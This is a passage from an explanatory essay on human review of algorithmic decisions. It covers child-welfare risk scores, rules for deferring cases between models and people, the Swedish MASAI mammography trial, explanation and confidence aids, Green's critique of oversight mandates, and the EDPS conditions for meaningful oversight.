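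Grimon and Mills similarly found in the Colorado trial that showing workers the score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children. They suggest that workers who lack an outside benchmark fall back on stereotypes, and that a low score gave them a better basis for judgment. However, only 4 percent of the children in that county's system were Black, so the finding rests on few cases.

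This helps to explain why the results from Kentucky and Pennsylvania differ so much. In both places, people treated Black defendants or families more harshly than white ones with the same recommendation. Kentucky judges could refuse a recommendation of leniency, and did so more often for Black defendants. In Allegheny County, the strongest recommendation was to investigate, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. The racial gap narrowed mostly among these high-risk reports, where workers had the least freedom to treat families with the same score differently. No study has compared the two arrangements directly, and bail differs from child protection in many other ways.

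### What the smaller gap cost in accuracy

The gap could also narrow because workers ignored children in danger, which would not be an improvement. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child was removed from home within two years or reported again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. On the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 percent of children and the workers for 46.5 percent, so the smaller gap seemed to come with a 4.5-point loss of accuracy. On the corrected data, the workers were right for 50.4 percent and the tool for 48.4 percent. Stapleton and colleagues therefore no longer draw any conclusion about which was more accurate.

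Better data may not settle the question, because the decision affects the outcome. An investigation can lead to a child's removal, while a family that nobody investigates is more likely to be reported again. The workers also told Cheng and colleagues that they considered a child's immediate safety, not only what might happen over the next two years. If a worker sends help to a neglected child in time to prevent a removal, that decision could be counted as a mistake because no removal followed.

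The results are more encouraging when compared with the period before the tool. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that, in that period, Black children were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to be investigated than white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Differences in danger therefore explained little of the original gap, and much of it could close without leaving more children at risk. After the tool was introduced, both unnecessary investigations and missed cases became less common for both Black and white children. They judged both kinds of error by whether a child was later removed from home, but the same agency takes part in that decision, which may itself be biased.

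## Ways of organising review, and what they achieve

In most of the studies so far, a person saw the machine's output on every case and could change it. An organisation can instead let the machine decide some cases alone and give people the rest. A rule that divides the work this way is called *deferral*. To minimise errors, the rule should pass a case to a person when that person is more likely than the model to be right.

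Suppose that a model is right on 97 percent of 800 easy cases and 70 percent of 200 hard ones.

| Who decides the 200 hard cases | Errors on the 800 | Errors on the 200 | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 24 | 60 | 84 |
| People who are right on 80% of them | 24 | 40 | 64 |
| People who are right on 65% of them | 24 | 70 | 94 |

The 200 cases are equally hard for the model in every row, so the model's uncertainty is not enough reason to pass them to people. People's average accuracy is also a poor guide. People who are right on 85 percent of all 1,000 cases might be right on 80 percent of the hard ones and about 86 percent of the easy ones, in which case deferral removes 20 errors. They might instead be right on 65 percent of the hard ones and 90 percent of the easy ones, and then deferral adds 10 errors. An organisation therefore has to measure how accurate people are on the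 kind of case it plans to send them, especially since texts that are hard for models are often hard for people as well.

Deferral takes less time than reviewing everything, and it prevents reviewers from overturning the model's correct answers on the 800 easy cases. But reviewers also never see the 24 errors the model makes on those cases. The model is confident in these wrong answers, and they can include errors caused by biased data.

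### How a machine learns when to defer

Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *Too Much of the Same*, tested three ways of building such a rule. The simplest, selective prediction, passes a case to a person when the model's confidence in its best answer falls below a threshold. If an organisation has enough people to decide 10 percent of cases, it picks the threshold that would have passed on 10 percent of held-back examples. This method does not account for how well people decide the cases they receive.

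Another method trains a second model to predict when the person will be wrong, and compares the two confidence scores. It needs past cases for which the organisation has both the right answer and the person's own answer. The third method trains the model and the deferral rule together, and aims to minimise the errors of whoever makes each decision:

errors = (cases kept, model wrong) + (cases passed on, person wrong)

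The model can then afford to be bad at cases that people handle well.

All this assumes that people's accuracy on a case doesn't depend on which other cases they receive. Pesenti and colleagues published evidence against this in August 2026. They first showed that deferral can send people a lopsided mix of cases. In a set of chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3 percent of the training examples. Deferral rules that passed on 10 percent of all X-rays passed on between 38 and 48 percent of those in the rarer class. In a collection of tweets, the researchers made one class rare in training, and that class then made up about 90 percent of the tweets people would have received.

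They then asked 226 online participants to sort 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. One group received an even mix. In the other two groups, 90 percent of the images were of one kind. Participants were not told the mix and got no feedback.

| Share of the images that were of this kind | Right on smooth galaxies | Right on non-smooth galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 86% |
| 50% | 72% | about 78% |
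| 90% | 62% | about 65% |

The figures marked "about" were calculated from the published averages. People did worst on whichever kind was common, which is the reverse of the prevalence effect. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected a fairly even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. An exploratory analysis of the lopsided groups found that an answer that broke such a run was more likely to be wrong the longer the run had lasted. The lack of feedback may also have mattered, since feedback helps people learn that targets are rare.

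Overall, participants were right on 75 percent of images with an even mix and about 65 percent with a lopsided one. In the worked example, 75 percent accuracy on the hard cases would give 74 errors and 65 percent would give 94, compared with the model's 84, so the mix could determine whether deferring to the same people helps or harms. The participants were amateurs doing an unfamiliar task, so the effect may differ in size for specialists. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the mix may be uneven, which would take almost no effort, but they have not tested this.

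### Dividing the work in Swedish breast screening

The main randomised test of dividing work between machine and reader is the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading without AI or to screening supported by AI.

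In the AI arm of the trial reported in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious spots, but the radiologists were told to look at the marks only after their own reading.

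The software determined how much human attention each mammogram got, but this was not deferral in the strict sense, because a radiologist still read every one. The radiologists could also see the risk score, and the researchers hoped to use the prevalence effect to improve their readings. Radiologists should raise fewer false alarms when they know that cancer is very unlikely, and miss fewer cancers when they know that it is fairly likely.

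*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results, which cover the trial's main outcome, *interval cancers*. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. The table combines these results with the earlier ones.

| | With AI | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
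| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

In ordinary cancer screening, radiologists using AI did 44 percent less reading and found 29 percent more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

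The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. The trial was designed to show that AI support did not raise their rate by more than 20 percent. The estimated rate ratio was 0.88 (95 percent CI 0.65 to 1.18), which met that criterion, but the apparent reduction could be due to chance.

The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, a difference of 11. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all of those would otherwise have been diagnosed within two years, interval cancers should have fallen by about 76, but even the most favourable end of the confidence interval implies a fall of only about 33. Many of the extra cancers would therefore probably have gone undiagnosed for longer. Finding them early may have made treatment easier, but some might never have caused harm. The rise from 73.8 to 80.5 percent does not show how often early detection helped, because every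 extra cancer found at screening raises the percentage, whether or not the woman benefits.

The types of cancer found are partly reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and low-grade cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue did not increase. But among invasive cancers, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. Finding fewer women with advanced cancer at later screenings would be better evidence of benefit.

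The radiologists made an important contribution by declining to recall most of the women whom the software rated as highest risk. The software placed about 1.2 percent of examinations in an extra-high-risk group, and readers had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9 percent. Recalling all of them would have added about 400 recalls to the 1,110 that took place. Hernström and colleagues conclude that radiologists' power to make the final decision kept false alarms low. That is plausible, but a full test would need a group in which the software decided alone, and a count of the cancers among the women whom radiologists chose not to recall. The trial also tested the division of work, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot separate the effect of the first from that of the other two.

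The study involved sixteen radiologists, most of them very experienced, used one supplier's software, and took place in a country that recalls few women. Results elsewhere vary with how the review is organised. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort examinations by risk left cancer detection about the same (ratio 1.02) and reduced recalls by 11 percent. Detection held steady partly because each study set its threshold to preserve it. When AI replaced one of two human readers, the effect on recalls ranged from a modest fall to a 90 percent rise. The large rises came from studies in which a flag from either the human or the AI was enough for a recall.

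*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* also reports gains from everyday use. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, with a similar recall rate. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 while the workload fell by a third. Neither study assigned women at random, so other differences could explain part of these gains.

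### Why an aid can help in a trial and harm in practice

An organisation can give reviewers aids to help them judge the machine's output. To be useful, an aid must improve decisions when the output is wrong more than it worsens them when the output is right.

The reviewer described earlier corrects 40 percent of errors and changes 3 percent of right answers to wrong ones. If a warning makes this person more suspicious, the figures might rise to 50 and 5 percent.

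| Effect of the warning, per 1,000 outputs | 500 wrong | 100 wrong | 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra errors corrected | 50 | 10 | 2 |
| Extra right answers spoiled | 10 | 18 | about 20 |
| Change in total errors | −40 | +8 | about +18 |

The warning appears very effective when half of the outputs are wrong but does harm when few are. Experimenters often plant many errors so that they have enough to study. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, for instance, physicians received flawed advice from ChatGPT in three of six cases. An aid that succeeds at that error rate could still increase errors in a hospital with more accurate software. Trials should therefore report the aid's effect separately for right and wrong advice, so that a hospital can calculate the net effect at its own error rate.

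A better aid would make people suspicious only where they have reason to be. Qazi and colleagues tested a nudge with this aim in a later randomised trial of 72 physicians. Such a nudge is useful only if it leads physicians to reject more bad advice without also rejecting much more good advice.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

Explanations of the model's reasoning are the most popular aid, but on average they add little. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who had only the model's advice and people who also had an explanation. Explanations improved accuracy by 0.07 standard deviations, which was not significantly different from zero (95 percent CI −0.15 to 0.30). People with both did better than people with neither by 0.59 standard deviations,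 but that difference mostly reflects the value of the advice.

Larger effects in opposite directions can average out to a small one. If explanations make people trust the model more, they help when it is right and hurt when it is wrong. For example, if 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, an explanation might lower the share of errors that reviewers correct from 40 to 30 percent, and the share of right answers they spoil from 3 to 2 percent. Reviewers would then correct 10 fewer errors and spoil 9 fewer right answers, so the number of correct final answers would fall by only one.

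There is some direct evidence that explanations can do harm. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation, the clinicians chose significantly less accurately. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites research in which explanations increased trust even when they had nothing to do with how the algorithm worked. However, the EDPS also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations can reduce over-reliance when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have something to gain by being right. This fits the earlier point about the effort of checking.

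Showing reviewers the model's uncertainty is more promising in principle, because uncertainty can differ between right and wrong outputs. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and that the model's confidence is low for 70 of the wrong outputs and 130 of the right ones. Suppose also that a reviewer corrects 40 percent of the wrong outputs they check and introduces errors into 3 percent of the right ones. Reviewing only the 200 low-confidence outputs would correct 28 errors and introduce about 4, leaving 76. Reviewing all 1,000 would correct 40 and introduce 27, leaving 87.

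However, neither confidence displays nor explanations made a significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues. The displays may have failed because the machine's confidence is often a poorer guide than in this example, as it was in the experiment by Xu, Dahmani and colleagues. The EDPS recommends confidence displays partly because of a study in which 27 radiologists became much less accurate when an AI gave them wrong suggestions about mammograms. That study is good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead experts, but it did not show that confidence displays prevent this.

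### Green's case against requiring oversight

These mixed results matter for law as well as design, because many governments already require human oversight. Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other official documents about government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, fourteen stress human discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

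Green starts with critics' objections that such algorithms make mistakes, discriminate and cannot adapt to individual circumstances. Policymakers respond by requiring a person who can override the algorithm. But most of the evidence suggests that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. The objections therefore still stand, while the requirement makes them seem resolved, which Green calls a false sense of security. He argues that if officials don't trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it.

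Green's clearest example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their discretion. The court upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can improve decisions only by changing some of them, so a score that isn't allowed to change any is useless.

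Requiring human oversight also shifts blame to the overseers. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the technology's suppliers blamed the investigators. But the chief had chosen to use the system and admitted that it was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Green would make agencies justify an algorithm before they use it. An agency would have to show in writing that the use should not be banned outright, that the algorithm is trustworthy enough for the stakes, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual discretion. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency would also need evidence that they can, from experiments first with laypeople and then with the professionals who would do the job. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar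 procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may use only with the city council's approval.

The argument's weakest claim is that oversight requirements make bad algorithms more acceptable. Green shows that courts and agencies cite human discretion when they defend their tools, but this does not prove that they would have dropped the tools or examined them more carefully if the law had not required a reviewer. His claim about human ability has more support, but it does not apply to every arrangement. He acknowledges that child-welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode many faulty scores, and the Colorado and MASAI trials have since shown good results for particular ways of combining people and software.

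### Can better design answer the criticism?

One reply to Green is that organisations can design review better and test it. He accepts that some improvement is likely. He suggests asking people for a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's, though this gave no lasting protection in the heart-sound experiment. He also suggests studying whether requiring written reasons and a supervisor's approval for overrides helps.

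He remains sceptical for several reasons. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than people do, then ask the same people to check the predictions, which can be harder than making them. Policies also require both consistent rules and individual discretion, without specifying which takes priority. Even perfect review would not make an unjust use of technology just. On this view, if police should not use facial recognition at all, a reviewer who catches its errors only makes police use of it harder to abolish.

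The last point matters, but only for some uses. Nobody objects to finding breast cancer, so better review of mammograms does not legitimise an unjust practice. For uses like this, the reply is close to Green's proposal. MASAI tested a specific division of work against the existing one, with the professionals who would do it, and measured what happened to patients, which is the kind of evidence Green wants agencies to produce. The two positions still differ on what should happen when nobody has such evidence. Most current policies let an agency go ahead if it appoints a reviewer. Green would presume that the review doesn't work until the agency shows otherwise.

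Laux, whose proposal the EDPS describes, also wants organisations to expect overseers to fail. He calls this *institutionalised distrust*. Organisations would have to justify the system in a report, rotate overseers, share decisions among several people, limit each body's powers, publish test results and let people challenge decisions in court. He concedes that these measures would not guarantee safety.

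### Dignity and the right to appeal

Another reply is that review protects people's dignity and their right to challenge a decision, even if it does not make decisions more accurate. Green himself mentions research in which people found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising, and the concern that people affected by automated decisions often receive no notice and cannot inspect or contest them. With some exceptions, Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing. Many of the policies Green surveyed let people ask a human to reconsider such a decision.

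Green objects that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many will not know about the right or have the means to use it, and help may come late. He also doubts that the reviewer will usually improve the decision.

The last objection is weaker for appeals than for routine review. People who appeal can supply facts the machine lacked, and appeals may also contain a larger share of wrong decisions. In an invented example, a machine wrongly turns down 20 of 1,000 applicants. Half of these 20 appeal, as do 3 percent of the other 980, so about a quarter of the roughly 39 appeals are justified. A reviewer who corrects 40 percent of wrong decisions and reverses 3 percent of correct ones would correct four of the appealed decisions and wrongly reverse about one. If the same reviewer checked all 1,000 decisions, they would correct eight but wrongly reverse about 29. Appeals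 improve accuracy here because the people affected choose which decisions are reviewed. But the ten people who were wrongly turned down and did not appeal get no correction, which is Green's point about burden.

Dignity does not justify every kind of review either. A clerk who approves the machine's answer without reading the file shows the applicant little respect. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which the EDPS uses as an example, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices sent to welfare recipients. Because management set targets for the number of notices, many staff processed them without a proper review, which protected neither accuracy nor dignity.

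### The EDPS's conditions for meaningful oversight

The EDPS adopts four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues. An overseer needs a means of intervening, the information to understand and evaluate the system's decisions, the agency to override them, and *fitting intentions*, such as a commitment to treat people fairly. Organisations as well as overseers are responsible for meeting these conditions. In Poland, advisers at job centres could formally override an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three groups. In practice they had little agency, because they had too much work and too little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

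The EDPS recommends stable working conditions, enough time for each case, and training that includes examples of the system's failures. It also suggests adding test cases with known answers to the work and having a second person judge important cases, ideally without knowing the first person's verdict. When there are too many decisions to review, people can check a sample that includes more of the risky or uncertain cases. A sample can reveal a pattern of errors, but usually too late for the people already affected. They should have a clear way to appeal, and what they report should reach the people who can change the system.

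These conditions give more practical guidance than a bare duty to enable oversight, such as Article 14 of the AI Act. The EDPS shares much of Green's view. It says oversight cannot make up for a system that is unreliable or violates fundamental rights, and it supports public evaluation and approval before an organisation uses a system.

But meeting the conditions does not guarantee good decisions. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm despite having the authority to override it. The EDPS therefore calls for standard ways to measure whether oversight works, and for regular outside audits. One such audit found that Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. An auditor would need to know how often the tool was right to tell whether the officers had good reason to agree or had stopped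 checking.
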